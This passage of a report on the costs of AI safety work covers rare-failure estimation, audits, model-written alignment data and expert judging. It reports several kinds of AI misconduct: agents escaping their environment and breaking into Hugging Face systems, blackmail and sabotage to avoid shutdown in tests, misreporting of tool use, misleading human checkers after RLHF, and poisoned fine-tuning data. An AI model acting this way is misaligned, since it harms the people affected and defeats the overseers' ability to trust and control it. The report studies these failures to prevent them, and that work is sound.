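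Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six. They expected the pattern to continue, but checking would have taken too much compute. Each forecast depends on ten prompts, so a different test set can change it a lot. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach and real users find new applications. Most experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

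### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by making failures more common. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version fails on 10% of tries and the original on one in 10,000, the failures get an average weight of a thousandth, which restores the original rate. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would need 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. In their own comparisons, the method matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

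Liu and colleagues' method generates many responses in parallel, without building a second model. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then makes extra copies of responses from rare groups, drops some from common groups, and adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. The choice of groups affects how many samples are needed, but the estimate is correct on average for any grouping.

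Both methods estimate the risk of a given prompt, so someone still has to supply the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

### Replaying real conversations

Past conversations can supply realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write it instead (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across four releases, the team analysed about 1.3 million conversations. At 1.5 cents each, a million replies of 1,000 tokens would cost about $15,000 to generate, plus the cost of checking them.

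The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Much of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live product, and OpenAI can fix these differences.

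Replay is still subject to the 3/p rule. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the earlier model lacked.

### Rebuilding the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) asked in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* whether better testing could have predicted the incident. They divided it into four misbehaviours: writing inappropriately to shared infrastructure, asking other agents for help, sharing solutions with other agents, and reaching external systems.

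They first rebuilt each situation by hand with simulated services and publicly available models, and ran 64 trials per behaviour for each model. This took a lot of skilled work, and they credit their success to knowing what they were looking for. They then built an automated version on top of Petri. The auditor received a general description of the behaviour and little or no information about the original incident, and had to invent a scenario to elicit the behaviour. GLM 5.2, a publicly available model, served as both auditor and tested model, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge.

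The automated audits elicited all four behaviours, but at very different rates. Requests for help from other agents were the rarest and accounted for most of the total cost. The 1.6/p rule explains how this can happen. Suppose three behaviours each appear in one audit out of 10 and a fourth in one out of 200. Finding each with 80% probability takes 320 audits for the rare behaviour, 87% of the total, and 16 for each of the others.

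Slocum and colleagues then ran the audits in waves. Between waves, another model reviewed the results and suggested new ideas for the auditors to try. This loop reduced the compute needed for an 80% chance of eliciting the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2. In the example above, the same saving would cut the 320 audits to about 145 and the total bill by almost half. The team tested the loop only on that behaviour, so the saving may differ for others.

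The rates also depend heavily on the setting. In the hand-built version, adding one sentence telling the model it had been trained to collaborate with other agents made requests for help much more common. Slocum and colleagues had simplified the original systems and had to guess what information the agents could see, so their rates can't be used to estimate how likely the incident was. The experiment is better evidence for testing the steps of an incident separately. If four steps each occur independently in one trial out of 10, all four will occur together in one out of 10,000. Finding the whole sequence with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials, while finding the steps separately would take about 30 trials each, or 120 in total.

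### Choosing what to look for

The cheaper approach works only if someone has already identified the steps. Slocum and colleagues note that standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the four behaviours and AI safety researchers hadn't singled them out as especially worrying. They gave their system the behaviours, so it only had to find scenarios that produced them.

Petri likewise depends on people to decide what to test. Users can run its built-in seed instructions or write their own, and they choose the dimensions on which the judge scores each conversation. A long list of dimensions doesn't guarantee wide coverage. A sabotage dimension, for example, is of little use if no scenario gives the model a chance to sabotage anything. *When No Benchmark Exists* found that 13 of Petri's 38 default dimensions never registered anything in its tests, and another eight did so in fewer than 5%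 of conversations.

Replaying real conversations reduces this dependence, because users supply the situations and an automated audit can search the replies for unfamiliar problems. Williams and colleagues showed that such a search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared. That was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the releases they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about whether the search would notice a rare problem.

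More compute can therefore allow more trials of behaviours that people have listed, and it can sometimes reveal a common one that they haven't. Automated researchers that use audit scores to compare training methods also miss behaviours that no audit tests for, because those behaviours can't affect the scores.

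## Replacing human labels with model-generated training data

After red teaming finds failures, a developer needs training data to correct them. Human labels cost $5 to $20 each and take weeks to arrive. Choosing more informative pairs of responses can reduce the number of labels needed, by about tenfold in a simulated experiment by Asghari and colleagues. Using a model as the judge cuts costs further because developers don't pay people for labels. Since 2022, developers have used models to write whole training sets as well as judge responses.

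### How AI feedback works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and wanted to make it harmless without collecting human judgements about harm. People supplied about ten principles in plain English, which the researchers called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

In the first stage, the model wrote its own training examples. The researchers gave it prompts that red teamers had used to provoke harmful answers, and its answers were usually harmful. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next they told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version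 advised against the idea. They repeated the critique and revision several times, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

The second stage produced preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A model then received the prompt, both responses and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question, and picked the better response. These choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model was also trained on human labels for helpfulness, so the method replaced only some of the human labelling.

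Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with AI feedback to models trained on human labels for harmlessness, partly because the human labels were flawed. Workers had rewarded evasive answers, so Anthropic's earlier model often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of a conversation. Correcting this with human labels would have taken new instructions and another round of labelling, whereas with AI feedback the team could edit a principle and run the process again.

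That shorter cycle was probably worth more than the money saved. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels at the time. Anthropic's red-teaming crowdworkers earned 40 cents to $1.90 per label, and at those rates 50,000 labels would have cost $20,000 to $95,000 in pay.

### What a model's label costs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) then compared human and model labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, a language model, label pairs of responses that people had already labelled. The model judged each pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model-generated labels, and used each to train a much smaller language model.

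Human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the fine-tuned starting model about as often as they preferred the model trained with human feedback. The rates were 71% and 73% for summaries of Reddit posts, and 63% and 64% for helpful conversation. On prompts meant to test harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. Training on a mixture of both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

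Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs about 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person, an elevenfold difference. Both figures are now out of date. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) estimates the cost of a later Meta experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter model wrote prompts, answered them and judged its own answers. The GPU time for the 10,906 resulting pairs cost about $280, or 2.6 cents per pair. Training on the data accounted for nearly half of that, and writing and judging alone cost 1.3 cents per pair. Sarr assumed that chips are as efficient at generating text as at pretraining, so the true figure may be about twice as high.

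The best like-for-like comparison is from Banerjee and colleagues, who estimated in 2026 that a model's label costs a cent or two and a crowdworker's costs $1.30 to $1.55, roughly a hundred times as much. In Sarr's own comparison, human labels cost only 11 to 26 times as much as a model's, because it uses a human price of 30 to 67 cents. A developer might pay a vendor $10 for a finished label, nearly 400 times the 2.6 cents for a model's label, although the $10 usually also buys checks by several people.

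Labeling agent rollouts costs more than labeling short chats, whether a model or a person does it. A model judge that compares two 100,000-token rollouts in both orders reads 400,000 tokens. That costs at most $6 at $15 per million tokens, about as much as a person's label on a short chat. A person making the same comparison would have to read about 150,000 words, which takes ten hours at 250 words a minute and costs $1,000 at an expert's rate of $100 an hour.

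A developer can also train a model without labels or a reward model. Lee and colleagues had a judge model score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. The judge scores each new response as the trained model changes, so there are no stored labels to become outdated. A judge that gives only a score uses about as much compute as a reward model of the same size.

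### Noise and bias

Model-generated labels are cheap but can still be wrong, and a model's errors differ from people's. Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". People make many mistakes, but not all the same ones, so extra labels cancel some of them out. If each person picks the better response 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen is right 95% of the time.

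A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than any one of the human labellers. But if its errors come from a consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers, asking it fifteen times doesn't raise its accuracy above 90%. A reward model trained on its labels learns the same bias, and reinforcement learning then exploits it.

Lambert recommends that beginners try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. Some teams send the hardest pairs to people and the rest to a model. If a developer with 100,000 pairs sends 5% to people at $10 each and the rest to a model at 2 cents each, the labels cost about $52,000 instead of $1 million. Human labels account for most of that cost, so the total depends mainly on how many pairs are too hard for the model to judge.

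### Training on reasons

Models now also write training conversations for behaviour that no one has labelled. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such data to correct a serious failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes took harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

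Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of model-written conversations.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
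| The same kind of scenarios, with better reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 conversations, after a judge model had removed any in which the assistant gave in to temptation. Every remaining example showed the assistant acting correctly in a situation much like the test, but the rate fell by only seven percentage points.

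For the next set, the researchers gave the writing model extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every conversation, but it spent more of each response explaining its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%.

In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. This set matched the result of the 85-million-token set with 28 times fewer tokens. The model trained on it also did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in a broader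 automated assessment, which is better evidence that the training carried over to other situations. Anthropic had seen the weakness of training close to a test in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude wrote the advice set in six steps. It split the constitution, by then a long document about how Claude should behave, into sections and invented a scenario for each. It drafted the user's message, reviewed and improved that message, and wrote a response under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Without the step that improved the user's message, the misbehaviour rate rose only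 to 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, close to the rate with no extra training.

The final rewrite adds only one more pass over each response, and a developer that skips it to save model calls would lose most of the benefit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted this kind of pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026, likewise advises teams on a tight budget to save their most expensive model for the critique and rewriting stage.

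Kutasov and colleagues also tested a much larger dataset. Before any chat training, they trained models on documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew to around 350 million tokens. It used about a hundred times as many tokens as the advice set and produced a smaller improvement, though the starting models and tests differed. Models remembered the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form.

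### Documents first, examples second

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's research fellows, measured how far synthetic documents reduce the need for examples. The model reads these documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They discuss the model spec, which sets out the model's intended behaviour, and the reasons behind the spec.

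A small experiment shows why this might help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fit both explanations, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

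In the main experiment's tests, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. Documents and fine-tuning together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14% respectively.

Li and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples left out the reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they included it.

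These ratios leave out the 41 million tokens of documents. If fine-tuning alone needs F tokens and the documents reduce that by a factor of g, the two totals are

without documents: F

with documents: 41 million + F/g

Adding the documents reduces the total number of training tokens only if the original example set exceeds about 46 million tokens for a tenfold reduction in examples, or 42 million for a 40-fold or 60-fold reduction. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per example, a set of 80,000 examples has 80 million tokens. A tenfold reduction in examples lowers the total, including the documents, to 49 million tokens, a factor of 1.6. A 60-fold reduction lowers it to 42 million, a factor of 1.9. For a set of 10,000 examples, or 10 million tokens, adding the documents more than quadruples the total.

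The documents may still be worthwhile, because examples often cost far more per token. If an expert has to check every example at $40, cutting 10,000 examples to 250 saves $390,000, while writing the documents costs a few thousand dollars at most. Developers can also reuse one collection of documents with many fine-tuning sets. But if a model writes and checks the examples too, using fewer examples mostly saves tokens that cost very little.

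The advantage can also disappear with more data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning caught up with the combined method at the largest dataset sizes, where both almost eliminated misbehaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may therefore add little for developers who do a lot of reasoning training, and that only a harder test could settle this. Each scaling curve also came from a single training run per setting.

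The email-agent tests in *Model Spec Midtraining* also differed from the way developers would use the method. The researchers explained in replies to readers of the LessWrong version that they gave the documents to models that had already learned to act as assistants. Normally the documents would come before any chat training.

### The size of the data and the size of the bill

These volumes are all tiny next to the data used for pretraining. The table compares them with the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, and estimates the cost of writing the data.

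| Data | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 0.00003% | $120 |
| Documents about a model spec | 41 million | 0.0004% | $1,600 |
| Scenarios like the tests | 85 million | 0.0009% | $3,300 |
| Documents about the constitution | 300 million | 0.003% | $11,500 |

The costs follow from

writing cost = tokens kept × times written ÷ share kept × price per token

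A model writes each text twice, first as a draft and then as a rewrite, at $15 per million tokens. The share kept comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt this kind of pipeline with published methods. Models drafted and rewrote about 294,000 documents, and a judge model and some mechanical checks accepted 78% of them. The formula leaves out the tokens that models read, including the instructions and the constitution. Even if reading tripled the cost, the advice set would come to less than $400. People writing 500 words an hour at $100 an hour would need about 4,500 hours and $450,000 to write as much.

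Training on the data also takes little compute. Each token takes about the same compute as in pretraining, so the shares in the table approximate the shares of compute for a single pass. Real runs use more compute than this. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues mixed 49.5 million tokens of documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times, for a total of 396 million tokens. That is still only 0.004% of the pretraining run in the example.

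Most of the money goes on finding out which data works. Kutasov and colleagues tried eight different instructions for the writing model and call trying many dataset variants one of the most important parts of the work. Each variant has to be tested, and 1,500 basic audits at $1.44 each cost about $2,200, nearly 20 times as much as writing the advice set. Testing twenty variants this way would cost about $45,000, compared with $120 for the final set.

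Failed attempts also take up staff time. Google DeepMind's team spent many staff-weeks without positive results from midtraining, which often made the model much less capable. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each researcher, ten staff-weeks would cost about $48,000. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped, because training a model that could already chat on the documents seemed to erase some of its skills. Developers have begun to give some of this trial and error to AI agents, which replaces staff time with compute.

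People also still choose the principles. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose theirs "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and later experiments suggest that the choice matters. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that added the reasons for each rule, and one that added more detailed sub-rules. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases after training on the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons. Google DeepMind's early, failed attempts used a short list of traits. Its best results came from a document that also explained how to weigh the traits against each other, although the team didn't test this difference separately.

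The cost of writing a good document doesn't rise with the size of the model, so it would shrink as a share of the budget as models grow. Deciding what a model should do in a hard case could still take many people a long time, and model calls can't replace that decision.

### Flaws in the writing model

A model that writes training data can pass on its own mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering their first set of conversations with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked worse than a simple judge that checked only whether the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how to behave in such situations. A developer with the same problem can't fix it by generating more data and filtering it with the same scores.

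Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice set because Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, was more likely to misbehave in the tests. A developer therefore has to check how a model behaves before using it to write training data, and may have to accept weaker prose or reasoning to get better behaviour.

Some flaws in training data appear only when the examples are taken together. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples of this behavior. Each example was reasonable on its own, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The team now has a model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns, merge the patterns into a list, and count how often each one appears. The team also mixes the new data with ordinary training data, which reduces the loss of other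 skills.

Removing a pattern from the training data only partly removes it from the model. Over a fifth of the team's examples opened by validating the user's feelings. After the team filtered these out, the share of the model's responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The score on a test for encouraging delusions, which the team had expected to improve, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the change in style.

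### Conflicting examples

Using little training data keeps this method's cost low, but also makes its effects easy to undo. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on four passes through 47.5 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

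When following the charter and saving money later meant choosing different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew over the one the charter favored, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

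A repeat of the email-agent experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* showed a milder version of the problem. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on documents plus good examples gave 6% misbehaviour, close to the published 5%. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite behaviour, the rate rose to 31%, about half the 65% seen without the documents.

A developer's post-training data comes from many sources, and some of it will probably reward behaviour that the constitution forbids. Checking a million examples of 1,000 tokens with a judge model would cost about $15,000 at $15 per million tokens, which is more than it cost to write any of the datasets in the table. The check works only if the judge can recognise when an example conflicts with the constitution.

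Rules with no examples are another weak point. In a separate experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples covering only five of the charter's seven deciding clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The improvement shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, so part of the benefit came from the examples. Some of the saving in Li and colleagues' experiment may also come from examples of good behaviour in the documents, which aren't counted as fine-tuning examples.

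These findings all come from invented settings, mostly with one training run per result. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better methods than the published ones. The experiments are therefore better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does.

### Saturated tests and larger models

The most impressive efficiency figures come from tests that the trained models almost never failed. The 3-million-token advice set and the 85-million-token set both left a failure rate of about 1%, but the two methods could differ a lot on a harder test, in either direction. The evidence for the 28-fold reduction in data therefore depends on the broader assessment, which Kutasov and colleagues caution covers a limited set of failures. The comparison between documents and large fine-tuning sets on Qwen3-32B has the same weakness.

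Later training may also remove the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three versions of a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On questions that closely resembled the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the two trained on documents scored about the same, and on the agent tests neither differed clearly from the third.

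By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The difference may lie in what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Their experiment used tasks aimed at harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and working code. The documents differed too, since OpenAI's were mostly about AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, not about the reasons for a constitution. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Results from Baines and colleagues suggest that the training method matters. In one of their models, reading the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

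Developers use much more compute on reinforcement learning for skills than they did a few years ago, so the OpenAI conditions are an important test. A developer can train on the alignment data again after the reinforcement learning, but then has to check that the model keeps its skills.

Nobody has shown how the amount of data needed changes with model size. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. The company has used the methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Baines and colleagues tested models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, and found that a change of a few per cent in the fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large increases in the number of documents.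 Writing the data for a larger model will probably stay cheap, since even a hundred times as much advice data would cost about $12,000. Developers would still need to budget separately for another round of variants, audits and staff time, because a dataset that worked on one model may not work on the next.

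## Judging work that people can barely check

Model-written training data costs little because a judge model can tell good examples from bad ones. On harder work, judge models can no longer do this, so developers go back to asking people. A human label for a chat response costs around $10, while one for a long piece of research or software can cost a hundred times as much and may still be wrong.

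### The price of a correct judgement

A simple formula covers most cases:

cost per useful judgement = hourly wage × hours of checking ÷ share of judgements that are informative

All three terms get worse as models improve. Harder work requires rarer experts, who charge more, and longer work takes more time to read and test. The third term is the probability that a judgement is informative. Suppose a rater knows the answer for half of the pairs of responses and guesses the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the rater picks the better response 75% of the time, although only half of the judgements contain any information. In general, a rater who is right with probability q gives an informative judgement with probability 2q − 1.

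Dividing by that share assumes the buyer can find and discard the guesses, for example by asking raters how confident they are. If the guesses stay in the data, they add noise as well as wasting money, and the number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the share.

| Rater is right | Informative share | Price multiplier, guesses removed | Price multiplier, guesses left in |
|---|---|---|---|
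| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 |

Accuracy therefore affects the cost of labeling more than wages do once raters start to struggle. Doubling the wage doubles the cost, but a fall in accuracy from 75% to 60% multiplies it by between 2.5 and 6. If raters consistently err in the same direction, the formula understates the problem, because extra labels repeat the error.

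### A judgement on 27 hours of work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

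Suppose checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it. METR assumed expert time costs $150 an hour when it compared the costs of human and AI research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, checking 27 hours of work would take 6.75 hours and cost about $1,000. Collecting 100,000 such labels, roughly the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would cost about $100 million and take 675,000 hours, or some 340 people working full-time for a year. That is between a quarter and two thirds of the estimated cost of pretraining a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If raters are right only 75% of the time, the labeling cost at least doubles. It could double again if each label compares two attempts and the checker has to work through both.

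The example takes only the 27-hour length from METR. A program can check the answers to the tasks behind that figure, so judging them takes almost no human time. The $1,000 applies to work of the same length that has no answer key, such as a research plan or a security review.

The length is uncertain, partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27 hours could put the price of a judgement as low as $440 or as high as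 $2,300.

The choice of checker matters even more. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time. If a specialist also checked work ten times faster, the price would fall to about $100 at the same wage. But specialists charge more, and a developer that needs 100,000 judgements may not find enough specialists in any one field.

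Most work inside AI companies is also still shorter than 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Checking a six-hour task would take an hour and a half and cost $225, so 100,000 such judgements would cost $22.5 million. That is a more realistic figure for 2026, but it would rise to $100 million if real work caught up with the benchmark.

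### What experts' agreement costs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides unusually good data on how long an expert needs to give a judgement that other experts would share. The data come from building a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt. They spent 90 minutes on every five prompts, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their scores.

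Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The table shows the cost of better agreement, calculated from the session lengths and the same $150 an hour.

| Judgements kept | Number | Agreement with other researchers | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
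| All first judgements | 328 | 53% | 10 minutes | $25 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% | 1.6 hours | $230 |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 18 | 83% | 5 hours | $750 |

The time per judgement rises so steeply because it includes the work on every discarded judgement. Agreement improved when the two partners talked, but not when Baig and colleagues simply averaged their first scores. The last row is based on 18 pairs, so its 83% could easily be off by ten points.

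The team got more pairs at a lower cost by also comparing proposals written for different prompts, which was possible because each researcher had scored every proposal on the same scale. The finished test has 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%, and cost about $150 a pair. However, the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs, so they provide less information than 92 separate judgements would.

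### Where no price buys a reliable answer

When raters do no better than chance, the informative share is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Doubling the spending only buys twice as many random judgments. This is the supply test for a bottleneck, and it needs a separate line in any estimate, because entering a very high price would suggest that a large enough budget solves the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for new evaluation methods because it expects people to be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on high-stakes tasks.

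The recorded discussions among the *TASTE* researchers give a rough idea of how much disagreement more spending could remove. The team had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 37% of them, someone had misread a proposal or didn't know of earlier work, the text was confusing, or the researchers differed over whether a proposal had to answer the prompt. More time, clearer writing or a better-read expert would fix most of these. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems or training techniques would behave, or from different views of what makes a proposal good. Settling how a technique will generalise requires an experiment, which costs far more than a judgement, and some of these experiments need models that don't exist yet.

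Short reviews can also hide how little a reviewer knows. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to how good the proposals were and partly to the limits of reviews of at most half an hour.

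Training can make a model's work harder to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers under time pressure, before and after RLHF. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24% on a reading test and 18% on a programming test. The same amount of checking can therefore produce fewer correct labels after a round of training than before it.

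### Whether a model can be the judge

AI feedback is the obvious alternative at these prices. A model's judgement on a pair of short proposals uses at most a few thousand output tokens, which cost a few cents. But on the 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels only 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48% at the lowest.

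The models' errors were also consistent, so asking again wouldn't remove them. Despite instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, the models based 42% of their explanations on this when both proposals came from the same prompt. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 such pairs. Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models, and several learned shallow rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

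All nine of the 19 models that came out after Fable 5 scored lower than it. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points, so the ranking of these models means little.

METR found a similar gap. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is hard to apply where nobody can score the attempts reliably. The skills a good judge needs are therefore also the hardest to train.

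Researchers call attempts to work around this problem "scalable oversight". Most of these attempts keep a person as the judge but change what the person has to look at.

### Critiques written by models

A critic model reads the work and lists its flaws, and the person checks the list instead of the whole work. This saves time because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. A reviewer might need a day to discover that a program fails on empty files but only a minute to confirm it.

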